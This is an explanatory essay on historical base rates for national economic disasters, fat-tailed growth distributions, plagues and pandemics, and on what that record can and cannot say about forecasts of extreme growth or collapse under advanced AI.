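# Base rates for extreme economic booms and collapses, and what they imply for growth under advanced AI

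## What counts as an extreme boom or collapse, and what is a fat tail?

Economists and technologists disagree about how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will change economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30 percent or more a year is possible by the end of the decade. Some forecasts also include collapse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites both Aschenbrenner's figure and the view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies.

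History is one of the few checks on such forecasts. Economists have annual output figures for dozens of countries back to the late nineteenth century, and much rougher estimates for the world over thousands of years, so they can count how often output has risen or fallen sharply. The usefulness of that count depends a good deal on how they define a boom or a collapse.

### Output, base rates and the two views

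Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth figures are adjusted for inflation, so a rise in prices alone doesn't count as growth. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr report that US GDP per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year on average since 1870, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression.

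Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. It equals the number of people multiplied by their average income. If population rises by 1 percent in a year and average income by 2 percent, GWP grows by about 3 percent.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. In *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) estimate a base rate of about 3.6 percent a year for national slumps of 10 percent or more. Their reference class for GDP is 35 countries with usable annual data from before 1914. Other researchers have estimated the odds of disaster from the Great Depression in the United States alone. Barro and Ursúa object that the United States has had so few disasters that their number is probably due to luck, and that the record of other countries is a better guide even for estimating the risk in America.

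Forecasting from a base rate is called taking the outside view, while the inside view starts from the particulars of the case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for checking inside views against outside ones, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, does this for world growth. The inside view is that growth in gross world product (GWP) should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with richer ones in technology. Roodman takes the outside view from a model of GWP since 10,000 BCE, in which growth explodes around the middle of this century. The outside view can therefore be the less cautious one. But it depends on the record used. An economist who points to 150 years of steady American growth is also taking an outside view, and reaches the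 opposite answer from a shorter record of a single country.

### Growth arithmetic

Because growth compounds, small differences in the growth rate matter more than they seem to. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
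| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise forecasters to decide first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the annual growth rate this requires. Becoming twice as rich requires 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. They suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if asked in this way. The exercise is useful, but it isn't evidence about AI, and Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

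A single year of fast growth, a higher level of output and a sustained rise in the growth rate are different things. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2 percent a year reaches 149 after twenty years.

- If it grows by 15 percent in the first year and by 2 percent in every later year, it reaches 168.
- If a new technology makes it 7 percent larger over the first decade and then adds nothing more, it reaches 159.
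- If growth moves to 5 percent and stays there, it reaches 265 and goes on pulling away.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts a forecast 7 percent gain in output into 0.68 points of growth a year for ten years, after which growth returns to its old trend. Public debate often compares a change in the level of output with an annual growth rate without converting either. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the dispute as between the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, and people who think growth of 30 percent a year is plausible. Acemoglu's figure is equivalent to less than 0.2 points of growth a year, so the two sides are even further apart than they first appear.

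A definition of collapse should also distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones. A country that loses a fifth of its output might recover it within two years, or never. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, cite research in which, on average, only about half of the fall in consumption during a disaster was permanent.

### Thresholds for disasters and booms

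Economists usually define a collapse, or "economic disaster", as a fall of at least 10 percent in GDP or consumption per person from peak to trough. Barro's 2006 study used 15 percent. The choice of threshold matters. When Barro and Jin raised theirs by five percentage points, the number of GDP disasters fell from 157 to 91 and the yearly probability from 3.8 to 2.1 percent.

The fall is measured from peak to trough, which takes three and a half years on average in Barro and Ursúa, so a "20 percent disaster" usually unfolds over more than one year. Its size also depends on whether the researcher measures GDP or consumption. In Britain, consumption per person fell by 17 percent in each world war while GDP rose, because the extra output went mostly to the military.

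The thresholds for booms are newer, and people set them with AI in mind. In August 2026 five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, agreed the terms of a wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. The comparison with the earlier peak is meant to exclude recoveries from a slump. If a country's GDP per person falls from 100 to 80 and returns to 100 the next year, it has grown by 25 percent that year but is no higher than before the slump.

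Explosive growth is a stronger term. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses it for GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also excludes rebounds in the same way, by requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its previous maximum.

Growth of 15 percent in one country is far less than growth of 30 percent worldwide. A country with a quarter of world output that grew by 15 percent would by itself add less than 4 points to GWP growth, so MacAskill could win even if the world were far from explosive growth. He could also win after a single fast year, whatever happened afterwards.

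### Fat tails, the normal curve and power laws

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are more likely than they would be under a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread). *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix 2016) uses this definition for stock-market returns, and it also applies to GDP.

Barro and Ursúa find that GDP per person in 31 countries has grown by an average of 2.0 percent a year since 1870, with an average standard deviation of 5.7 points. A one-year fall of 20 percent is 22 points below that mean, or 3.9 standard deviations. If growth followed a normal curve, a fall that large would happen about once in 18,000 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). Barro and Jin had 4,653 country-years of GDP data, so they would have had less than one chance in four of finding even one such fall.

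The same data contain 21 slumps of 32 percent or more. These built up over several years, but a normal distribution would still make them very rare. If each year's growth were an independent draw, the standard deviation over three and a half years would be only about 11 points, so a cumulative fall of 32 percent would lie more than three and a half standard deviations below the mean. In formal tests, Barro and Ursúa reject a normal distribution of GDP growth in 27 of the 31 countries. The extremes leaned towards disasters in 23 countries, but less strongly than they had expected.

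The estimated probability of an extreme year depends heavily on which years are used to measure the spread of growth. In the rich countries of the OECD, the average standard deviation of GDP growth was 8.9 percentage points from 1914 to 1947 and 2.8 points from 1948 to 2006. If growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2 percent, the chance of a fall of 20 percent or more is about 1 in 150 with the earlier spread and less than 1 in a hundred trillion with the later one. Pooling the two periods produces a fat tail even if growth is normal within each. Bottazzi and Dueñas (2012) found in *The Evolution of the Business Cycles and Growth Rates Distributions*, which covers 91 countries, that the variance of growth depends on a country's size, so pooling countries can also produce a fat tail.

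A power law is one kind of fat tail. The probability of an event larger than x is proportional to 1/x^ζ, where ζ is the exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 3, doubling x makes the event eight times rarer (2³ = 8), however large x already is. Under a normal curve, the ratio grows as x grows. With the standard deviation of 5.7 points, growth at least 20 points below the mean is about 180 times rarer than growth at least 10 points below it, and a shortfall of at least 40 points is about 200 million times rarer than one of at least 20. Gabaix makes a similar comparison for daily stock returns, which follow a power law with an exponent near 3. A move of at least ten standard deviations is 125 times rarer than a move of at least two, whereas a normal curve would make it about 10²² times rarer.

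Barro and Jin fitted a power law to economic disasters. They measured a disaster's size as the ratio of normal output to disaster output, so losing half of output counts as 2 and losing three quarters counts as 4. For the largest disasters they estimated an exponent of about 4, which makes a loss of three quarters 16 times rarer than a loss of half. For consumption, the 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 2.7 to 6.1, so the larger loss could be anywhere from about 6 to about 70 times rarer. Only 22 consumption crises were large enough to use in the estimate.

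Other researchers find fat tails of other shapes. In *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?*, Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2006) found that quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2005 fits a Laplace distribution, a tent-shaped curve with tails fatter than the normal curve's but thinner than any power law's. In *Global evidence on the distribution of GDP growth rates*, Williams, Baek and colleagues (2017) preferred the Cauchy distribution for almost all of the 167 countries they studied, using data from 1950 to 2011. Its tail behaves like a power law with an exponent of 1, so doubling the size of an event only halves its probability. These studies agree that growth rates are not normally distributed, but they disagree about the far end of the tail, which is the part that matters for a forecast of 30 percent growth.

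Fagiolo and colleagues also found that the tails of US GDP growth became thinner as they measured growth over longer periods, from one quarter up to six. Many forecasts about AI concern decades, and growth over that long a period may not have fat tails even if quarterly growth does.

### From past tails to future ones

Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that past growth had fat tails, that growth under AI will have fat tails, and that past growth is evidence about growth under AI. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the other two need separate arguments.

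A forecaster can have a fat-tailed view of growth under AI without relying on historical data. Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to growth of 2 percent and a 10 percent chance to growth of 30 percent. This forecast has a mean of 4.8 percent and a standard deviation of 8.4 points. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the chance of growth of 30 percent or more at about 1 in 740, rather than 1 in 10. The tail is fat because the forecaster is unsure which of two scenarios is right. Barro and Jin discuss a more general version from the economist Martin Weitzman, in which someone who believes shocks follow a normal curve, but does not know how wide the curve is, ends up with a fat-tailed forecast.

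People also draw reassurance about the future from the historical record. *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes an estimated exponent near 5 for past disasters as a sign that downturns do not have long tails and so do not threaten civilisation. Barro and Jin are more careful about what such an exponent can show. Suppose there were a separate class of "super disasters" with a much fatter tail and a probability of 0.01 percent a year. Five thousand country-years of data would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none, in which case the exponent fitted to ordinary disasters would not reflect them. The same holds for booms. Using the record to argue that extreme outcomes under AI are likely or unlikely requires showing that the wars, depressions and growth spurts behind the old tails have something in common with what AI would do to output.

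## How often have national economies collapsed since 1870?

The main source for the base rate of national collapse is a dataset built by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa, which puts the rate at about 3.6 percent a year. That estimate is much less certain than it would be if the disasters had been independent, because two world wars and a depression produced so many of them. Barro began counting disasters to explain why shares have, over the long run, returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills, which looks like too much compensation for the risk of ordinary recessions. He proposed that investors also fear rare catastrophes, and to test this he had to find out how common and how large catastrophes are.

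### Counting from peak to trough

Barro and Ursúa use annual data on GDP per person and consumer spending per person. They require essentially complete data from before 1914, which 35 countries have for GDP and 22 for consumption. In each series, they measure the total fall from a peak to the next trough as a percentage of the peak. A fall of at least 10 percent counts as one disaster, however many years it took.

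American consumption in the Great Depression shows why Barro and Ursúa combine consecutive years. In a comment published with their article, the economist George Constantinides gives the yearly falls between 1929 and 1933 as 6.4, 3.9, 9.5 and 2.8 percent. No single year's fall reaches the threshold, but together they amount to a 21 percent fall, which counts as a disaster (0.936 × 0.961 × 0.905 × 0.972 = 0.79).

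Barro and Ursúa estimate the probability of a disaster by dividing the number of disasters by the number of normal years, meaning years outside any disaster. Their GDP data cover 4,511 country-years, of which 516 fell within 148 disasters and 3,995 were normal. A country not already in a disaster therefore had a 3.7 percent chance of entering one in a given year. For consumption, 87 disasters and 2,450 normal years give just under 3.6 percent. The average disaster lasted about three and a half years and reduced GDP by 21 percent or consumption by 22 percent. At these rates, a country has about three disasters a century and spends roughly one year in nine falling from a peak to a trough.

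Barro and Ursúa filled gaps in the data for Mexico and, for consumption, South Korea before publishing the article in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. The published version has 152 GDP disasters in 36 countries and 95 consumption disasters in 24, compared with 148 and 87 disasters in the working paper. The probabilities and average sizes are almost the same in both versions.

Barro's 2006 study makes disasters look rarer and worse. It found 60 disasters in 35 countries, with a yearly probability of 1.7 percent and an average fall of 29 percent. Most of the difference comes from its 15 percent threshold, which gives a probability of 2.0 percent when applied to Barro and Ursúa's newer GDP data.

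The method also counts some events that few people would call disasters. American GDP per person fell by 16 percent to a trough in 1947, mostly because the government stopped buying weapons, and consumption didn't fall at all. A base rate calculated from consumption is a better guide to living standards, although the consumption figures cover fewer countries.

### Two world wars and a depression

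The disasters are spread very unevenly over time. The table below uses the published GDP count, which totals 169 because it includes three countries whose data have too many gaps for the main sample.

| Period | GDP disasters | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Spanish Civil War and late 1930s | 5 | 17% |
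| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% |

The years from 1914 to 1945 make up less than a quarter of the record but contain 94 of the 169 disasters. Ten of the 15 disasters in the 1920s reached their trough in 1920 or 1921, just after the First World War and the influenza pandemic.

War also made disasters deeper. Barro and Ursúa matched 112 slumps that appear in both the GDP and the consumption data. In the 31 where the country was fighting, GDP fell by 27 percent on average and consumption by 32 percent. In the other 81, which include neutral countries during the world wars, the averages were 13 and 15 percent.

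Growth volatility follows the same pattern. The next table gives the average standard deviation of yearly growth in GDP per person, in percentage points.

| Countries | 1870–1913 | 1914–1947 | 1948–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 OECD members | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 11 others | 6.7 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| All 32 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 3.4 |

Outside the OECD, the middle period hardly stands out. Barro and Ursúa think the modest drop in the OECD between the first and last periods mostly reflects better statistics. Growth across the 32 countries averaged 1.4 percent a year in the middle period and 1.5 percent before 1914, so averages alone don't show most of what happened between 1914 and 1947.

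*Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, a later paper by Barro and Jin, builds this clustering into a statistical model of consumption in 42 economies from 1851 to 2012. In the model, the world is either in a disaster or not, and each country's own risk depends on which. The estimated probability of a world disaster is above 50 percent in only 14 years: 1914 to 1919, 1930, and 1939 to 1945. A country in normal conditions has a 0.66 percent chance of entering a disaster of its own in a year without a world disaster (about once in 150 years), compared with 36 percent in a year with one.

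The model's probabilities imply that about three quarters of national disasters begin during a world disaster. The raw GDP count gives a share nearer to half, probably because the model treats many of the milder slumps as ordinary volatility or measurement error. Either way, the 3.6 percent figure averages the very different risks in years with and without a world disaster, and almost no country has ever faced a risk of 3.6 percent in a particular year.

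Clustering also makes the average much less certain. If the 148 GDP disasters were independent, the 95 percent interval for the yearly probability would run from about 3.1 to 4.3 percent. But countries did not enter the Second World War independently. In the model, there were three separate world disasters in 162 years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 18 years to one every 260. Adding countries to the dataset doesn't narrow this range much, because every country went through the same three shocks.

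Outside the world disasters, the model identifies the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s, the Chilean coup of 1973, the violence and economic collapse in Peru in the late 1980s, and the end of Argentina's fixed exchange rate in 2001 and 2002. These local disasters had mostly political, military or financial causes. They are the better reference class for forecasting how often one country suffers a disaster that the rest of the world does not, and their rate is well below 3.6 percent.

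### The odds of losing a third or a half

Most disasters are close to the threshold, so the average fall of 21 percent is a poor guide to the size of the worst ones. Barro and Jin first fitted a single power law to the sizes of all 157 GDP disasters in a slightly updated version of the data, but it underestimated the share of large disasters. It predicted that fewer than 2 percent of GDP disasters would destroy at least half of output, but about 5 percent did.

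They then joined two power laws together, one for moderate disasters and one for severe ones, and let the data choose where the first gives way to the second. For GDP this happens at a fall of 32 percent and for consumption at 27.5 percent. The exponents are about 10.5 for moderate GDP disasters and 3.5 for severe ones. For consumption they are 10.1 and 4.2. (Barro and Jin print values that are higher by one, such as 4.5 and 5.2 for the severe disasters, because they write the formula for the density of the distribution.)

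The change of exponent makes the worst outcomes much more likely. Under the flatter curve for larger disasters, about a third of the GDP disasters that reach a fall of 32 percent go on to reach 50 percent. If the steep curve for moderate disasters continued past 32 percent, only about 4 percent of them would.

Barro and Jin don't give odds for particular sizes, but their fitted curves and their yearly disaster probability of 3.8 percent imply the following.

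| Fall from peak to trough | Share of disasters | Chance in a normal year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 30% or more | 15% | 0.58% | 170 years |
| GDP, 50% or more | 5% | 0.17% | 570 years |
| Consumption, 30% or more | 19% | 0.74% | 140 years |
| Consumption, 50% or more | 5% | 0.18% | 550 years |

The figures for a loss of half are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the upper GDP exponent runs from 2.4 to 6.1, so if the rest of the curve stays the same, the share of disasters that reach 50 percent could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 percent. Clustering is a bigger problem. Eight countries in Barro and Ursúa's published list lost at least half of their GDP per person, all in or just after the Second World War: Austria, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Taiwan. Germany's fall of 74 percent, with a trough in 1946, is the largest in the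 list.

The collapses behind the "once in 570 years" figure all happened in one war, which affected more than a fifth of the countries in the sample, so they were not independent events. A country's risk of losing half its output depends almost entirely on the risk of another war on that scale, and that risk cannot be estimated from a power law fitted to the sizes of past disasters.

### How much of the loss came back

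The peak-to-trough method measures only the fall, so it can't separate temporary losses from permanent ones. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) also covers the recovery, using data from 24 countries. It estimates that consumption reaches its lowest point after about six years, about 30 percent below where it would have been without the disaster. Roughly half of that gap later closes, leaving a permanent loss of about 15 percent.

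Barro and Jin's later model gives a similar average, with 44 percent of the fall recovered. The recovery is quick, with only 30 percent of the temporary part of a shock left after a year. But outcomes vary widely, and in simulations of the model, 42 percent of disasters end with consumption higher than it would have been otherwise. Barro and Jin suggest that some wars and depressions may have "cleansing" effects on institutions or the distribution of wealth. Their estimates for Germany and Japan after 1945 fit that idea, but the explanation is a guess, and in most cases the long-run effect is negative.

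The US record is again a poor guide to other countries. Barro and Ursúa point out that the trend in US GDP per person before 1914, extended forward, also fits the figures after 1950, as if the Depression and the war had no lasting effect. This is true of almost no other country. An economist who mainly studied US data could easily conclude that economies return to their earlier trend by themselves.

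Barro and Ursúa also tried to separate lasting losses from brief ones. They smoothed each series into a trend, using only the data available up to each year, and counted falls in the trend. This reduces the number of GDP disasters from 152 to 70 and consumption disasters from 95 to 43, but barely changes their average size. More than half of the disasters in the headline count were therefore short-lived or partly caused by data errors. A forecaster who cares about lasting collapse should start from a base rate of less than 2 percent a year.

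### Ordinary recessions

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2022) argue in *Disasters Everywhere* that no clean line separates disasters from normal times, although the 10 percent threshold implies one. In data on 17 advanced economies since 1870, they find that consumption growth is skewed towards bad outcomes and has fat tails, even without the war years. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 17 in their full sample and nearly 8 without the wars, compared with 3 for a normal curve. Some of that excess may come from pooling calm countries and periods with volatile ones.

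Their other test, described in detail in an earlier version (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2020), measures what happens to GDP after a recession begins. If GDP growth were a series of independent draws from a normal curve with the peacetime average and spread, any year of falling output would leave GDP about 4 percent below its trend, because choosing years with negative growth means choosing bad draws. Growth would then return to normal and the gap would stay the same. In the actual data, the gap keeps widening, and from the second year onwards it is significantly larger than the normal curve would produce.

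Barro's disasters alone could explain this result, so the researchers repeated the test without them and found the same thing. They then separated recessions that came with a financial crisis from those that didn't. The recessions with a financial crisis were worse, but the others also did more damage than a normal distribution predicts.

If they are right, the 10 percent threshold is a point on a continuum, so the exact base rate of "disasters" is less meaningful. It also means that the world wars, the easiest reason to dismiss the fat tails in the data, don't fully explain them. The peacetime tails are much thinner, though, and these tests give no evidence that an ordinary recession in a rich country has a realistic chance of turning into a loss of half of output.

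### Countries that stopped counting

Statistical offices tend to stop working in the years that matter most for counting collapses. Angus Maddison, whose dataset Barro used in 2006, often filled the resulting gaps with assumptions. He assumed that Belgian GDP moved in step with French GDP during both world wars, drew a straight line through Germany's figures for 1944 to 1946, and assumed a smooth trend for Mexico from 1910 to 1919, despite a revolution and a civil war. Barro and Ursúa replaced these assumptions where they could.

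The sample excludes countries whose data are missing for periods when disasters were likely. Malaysia and Singapore have data from 1900 but none for most of the Second World War, and Turkey's data begin in 1923, after the Ottoman collapse. Including these countries would have added many calm years while omitting the likely disasters. Excluding them avoids that distortion, but the sample is still limited to countries that were orderly enough to keep records.

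Ursúa reconstructed data for four difficult cases, China, Egypt, Russia and Turkey. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2011) adds these countries and extends the sample to 40, with 183 GDP disasters and 125 consumption disasters. The four additions account for 25 of the GDP disasters, or about six each, compared with an average of just over four in the earlier sample. Some of these 25 are among the largest on record. Russian GDP per person fell by 62 percent during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, Turkey's by 45 percent in the First World War, and China's by 50 percent between 1936 and 1946. With these countries included, the yearly probability of a GDP disaster is roughly 4 percent.

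The worst collapses may still be missing because, as Barro and Ursúa note, economies that are almost totally destroyed are unlikely to have data. Their sample also includes almost nothing from Africa beyond Egypt and South Africa. Poor data can also add false disasters, since a bad harvest estimate or a faulty price index can show a 10 percent slump that never happened. These errors are most likely among the 45 disasters before 1914, most of which were mild. The record therefore probably has too many small disasters and too few enormous ones, which would make the true tail fatter than the fitted one.

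### Collapses since 1990

Large collapses continued after 1945. The biggest recent one in the extended dataset is Russia's, where GDP per person fell by 48 percent between 1989 and 1998 as the planned economy broke down. Several other former Soviet republics had larger declines. Because Russia's collapse happened without a world war, it is perhaps the most useful single case for judging whether an industrial economy can lose half of its output through a failed change of economic system.

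Peru's GDP per person fell by 32 percent to a trough in 1992, and Argentina's fell by 22 percent to a trough in 2002. Finland's fell by 12 percent in the early 1990s, partly because its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Asian financial crisis, South Korea's consumption fell by 14 percent but its GDP fell by only 8 percent, so whether this counts as a disaster depends on the measure.

Barro and Ursúa found many slumps during the global financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, but none in their samples reached 10 percent. GDP fell by 9 percent in Iceland and Japan and by 8 percent in Finland and Russia. Iceland's consumption fell by 25 percent, but the country's consumption data don't go back far enough for the sample. In Barro and Jin's later model, the probability that 2008 was a world disaster is 0.1 percent, although Greece's long slump after 2009 counts as a national disaster.

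Barro and Ursúa's data miss more recent collapses, which happened after the data end or in countries they don't cover. Venezuela lost well over half of its output in the years after 2013, and Syria lost about half or more during its civil war, though estimates for both are rough. Ukraine lost more than a quarter in 2022 alone, after the Russian invasion. All three easily pass the threshold and fit the older pattern of war and political breakdown. Adding only these three to the count would bias the base rate upward, because they were picked for having collapsed. A fair base rate would also include the many years without a collapse in all the other countries that Barro and Ursúa left out.

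Rich countries have had far fewer disasters since the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa's published count includes only six GDP disasters in 21 OECD countries between the end of the war and 2006, including the American and British slumps of 1947. That is a rate of about 0.5 percent per country per year, compared with more than 2 percent in the other countries. An optimist can argue that the older record no longer applies to rich countries because central banks, deposit insurance and nuclear deterrence have made them safer.

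Barro and Jin estimate the chance of the world entering a disaster at 2.9 percent a year. If that risk had stayed constant, there would still have been about a 14 percent chance of getting from 1946 to 2012 without one. The absence of a world disaster in that period is some evidence that the risk has fallen, but it doesn't settle the question.

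## What did plagues, state failures and older collapses do to output?

National accounts begin too late to cover the deadliest events in history. To estimate output before the nineteenth century, economists have to use wages, prices and tax records, or in some societies pottery and ancient air trapped in ice. These older cases show that the base rates for disasters since 1870, which count falls in output per person, can miss large falls in total output. If a plague kills two fifths of a population, total output can fall by a similar share while output per person hardly falls.

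### The Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the share of Europeans who died at about 40 percent, while other estimates go up to 60 percent. About half of Italians and 55 percent of the English died, compared with 20 to 35 percent of people in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. The disease left buildings, tools and farmland intact, and a city's death rate was almost unrelated to its size, density or trade. Economists therefore use the Black Death as a natural experiment in what happens when an economy loses only people.

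Output per person fell at first during the Black Death, as farmers left crops in the fields and builders stopped work. Estimated GDP per person fell by 6 percent in England between 1348 and 1349, by 3.3 percent in Spain and by about 1.5 percent in northern Italy. All three falls were smaller than the 10 percent that usually defines an economic disaster.

Jedwab and colleagues give no figure for total output, but if 40 percent of people died and output per person fell by 6 percent, total output fell by 44 percent (0.60 × 0.94 = 0.56). Only a few of the national disasters since 1870 were that large.

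The standard explanation for what happened next comes from Thomas Malthus. In a farming economy the amount of land is fixed, so when the population shrinks, the survivors can give up the worst fields and each work more of the good land. A simple version of the model is Y = A·T^a·L^(1−a), where Y is output, A is technology, T is land, L is labour and a is the share of income that goes to landowners. If a is one half, losing 40 percent of the workers reduces total output by 23 percent but raises output per worker by 29 percent. In the model this gain is temporary, because richer families have more surviving children, so the population grows back and output per person returns to where it started.

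The size of the gain depends on land's share of income. Jedwab and colleagues calculate that land and other natural resources would have to account for about 75 percent of income for the Black Death to raise income per person by half. With a share of 30 percent, typical of poor countries today, the same formula gives a rise of only 18 percent. Total output would fall by 11 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

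The record fits the model unevenly. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 percent between 1348 and 1350. In England, where the government capped wages while prices rose by 27 percent, real wages fell by about a fifth over two years. They then climbed until the middle of the fifteenth century and declined as the population recovered. English GDP per person rose much less than wages, partly because trade networks had broken down and partly because people probably worked fewer days. In Spain, which already had plenty of land and few people, GDP per person fell until the end of the century.

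Wages and GDP per person rose by similar amounts in northern Italy, which makes it look like the best case for Malthus. Some of that agreement comes from the method, though, because historians estimate Italian GDP partly from incomes. The English figures are probably more reliable because they come from direct evidence on production.

Recovery took far longer than after a modern war. Plague kept returning, and in many parts of Europe the population kept shrinking until about 1450. On average, cities had regained their earlier size by 1500, a century and a half after the first outbreak, though Florence took several centuries. England had about 5 million people in 1300 and only about 3 million in 1500.

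### Influenza in 1918 and COVID-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is the deadliest for which economists have annual output data from many countries. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) estimate in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* that it killed 40 million people, or 2.1 percent of the world's population, including 16.7 million in India.

The influenza pandemic began in the last year of the First World War, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix their effects. Barro and colleagues separate them by comparing countries, many of which had severe influenza but took no part in the fighting. Using data for 42 countries from 1901 to 1929, they estimated how yearly growth in GDP per person varied with the share of the population that died of influenza that year and the share that died in combat.

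Each additional 1 percent of the population killed by influenza was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in GDP per person. At the worldwide death rate of 2.1 percent, this implies a fall of 6 percent in GDP and 8 percent in consumption. By the same method, the war reduced GDP by about 8 percent.

The influenza estimate is imprecise, because its standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 11 percent for the fall in GDP. Barro and colleagues also describe 6 percent as the effect in the "typical country", but that figure is based on the world death rate, which India's huge toll pulls up. The median country in their list lost about 1 percent of its people, which by their estimate implies a fall in GDP of about 3 percent.

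Combat deaths are also an incomplete measure of the war, because they don't capture blockades, lost trade or the sudden end of military orders, which affected neutral countries too. When Barro and colleagues removed effects common to all countries in each year, the estimated effect of influenza shrank only slightly. That is reassuring, but the adjustment can't remove wartime damage that was worse in the countries with more influenza. India's slump of 14.6 percent is close to what their estimates predict, but India also had a severe drought in 1918.

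US GDP per person fell by 12 percent between 1918 and 1921, but influenza killed only about 0.5 percent of Americans, which would explain a fall of 1.5 percent. The steepest drop came in 1921, long after the worst of the pandemic. An article on VoxEU, a website for economic research, uses the war to argue that heavy government demand can soften the economic damage from a pandemic. If so, the war may have hidden some of the harm influenza did in 1918. The data are not enough to determine whether the losses from influenza were permanent.

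COVID-19 did much more economic damage per death than the 1918 flu. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020. The official count was about 3.5 million deaths in the first 72 weeks, or less than 0.05 percent of the world's population. Even if the true toll was five times higher, the relationship between deaths and output in 1918 would predict a fall in output of only about 0.7 percent. Most of the damage came from people avoiding infection and from governments closing businesses. In spring 2020, Barro and colleagues were already describing governments as deliberately lowering GDP to slow the virus.

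World output recovered quickly, growing by about 6 percent in 2021 and passing its 2019 level that year, although it was still a few percent below its earlier trend. Factories, skills and supply networks had mostly survived, so output could return once people went back to work. The pandemic did push some countries past the threshold for a disaster, including rich countries at peace. GDP fell by about 10 percent in Britain and 11 percent in Spain.

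### How often large epidemics happen

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) finds an extremely fat tail in the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BCE that each killed more than a thousand people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million, because a few enormous plagues account for most of the deaths. For the largest epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb estimate a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, so an epidemic twice as deadly is only about 1.5 times rarer.

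A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite mean, so the average number of deaths per epidemic can keep jumping as new records arrive, however large the sample. The true mean must be finite, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the data so that the world population, 7.7 billion, becomes infinity, fit the power law to the transformed numbers, and convert the results back. The corrected average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

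They conclude that pandemics may pose an existential risk to humanity. But the method assumes the upper limit of 7.7 billion deaths, and nothing in the data shows that a disease could come close to it. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them as well as a power law does. Its tail is thinner than any power law's. There have been too few very large epidemics to tell which distribution is right, and the two give very different odds for a plague worse than any on record.

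Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent dataset of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments changed how epidemics end. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population and let the number of epidemics per year vary over time. Their exponent is about 0.7, close to Cirillo and Taleb's.

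| Event | Average interval at the 2000–2019 rate of outbreaks | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| As intense as COVID-19, by official deaths | 59 years | 1.7% |
| COVID-19 without controls, assuming eight times the deaths | 209 years | 0.5% |
| As intense as the 1918 influenza | 400 years | 0.25% |

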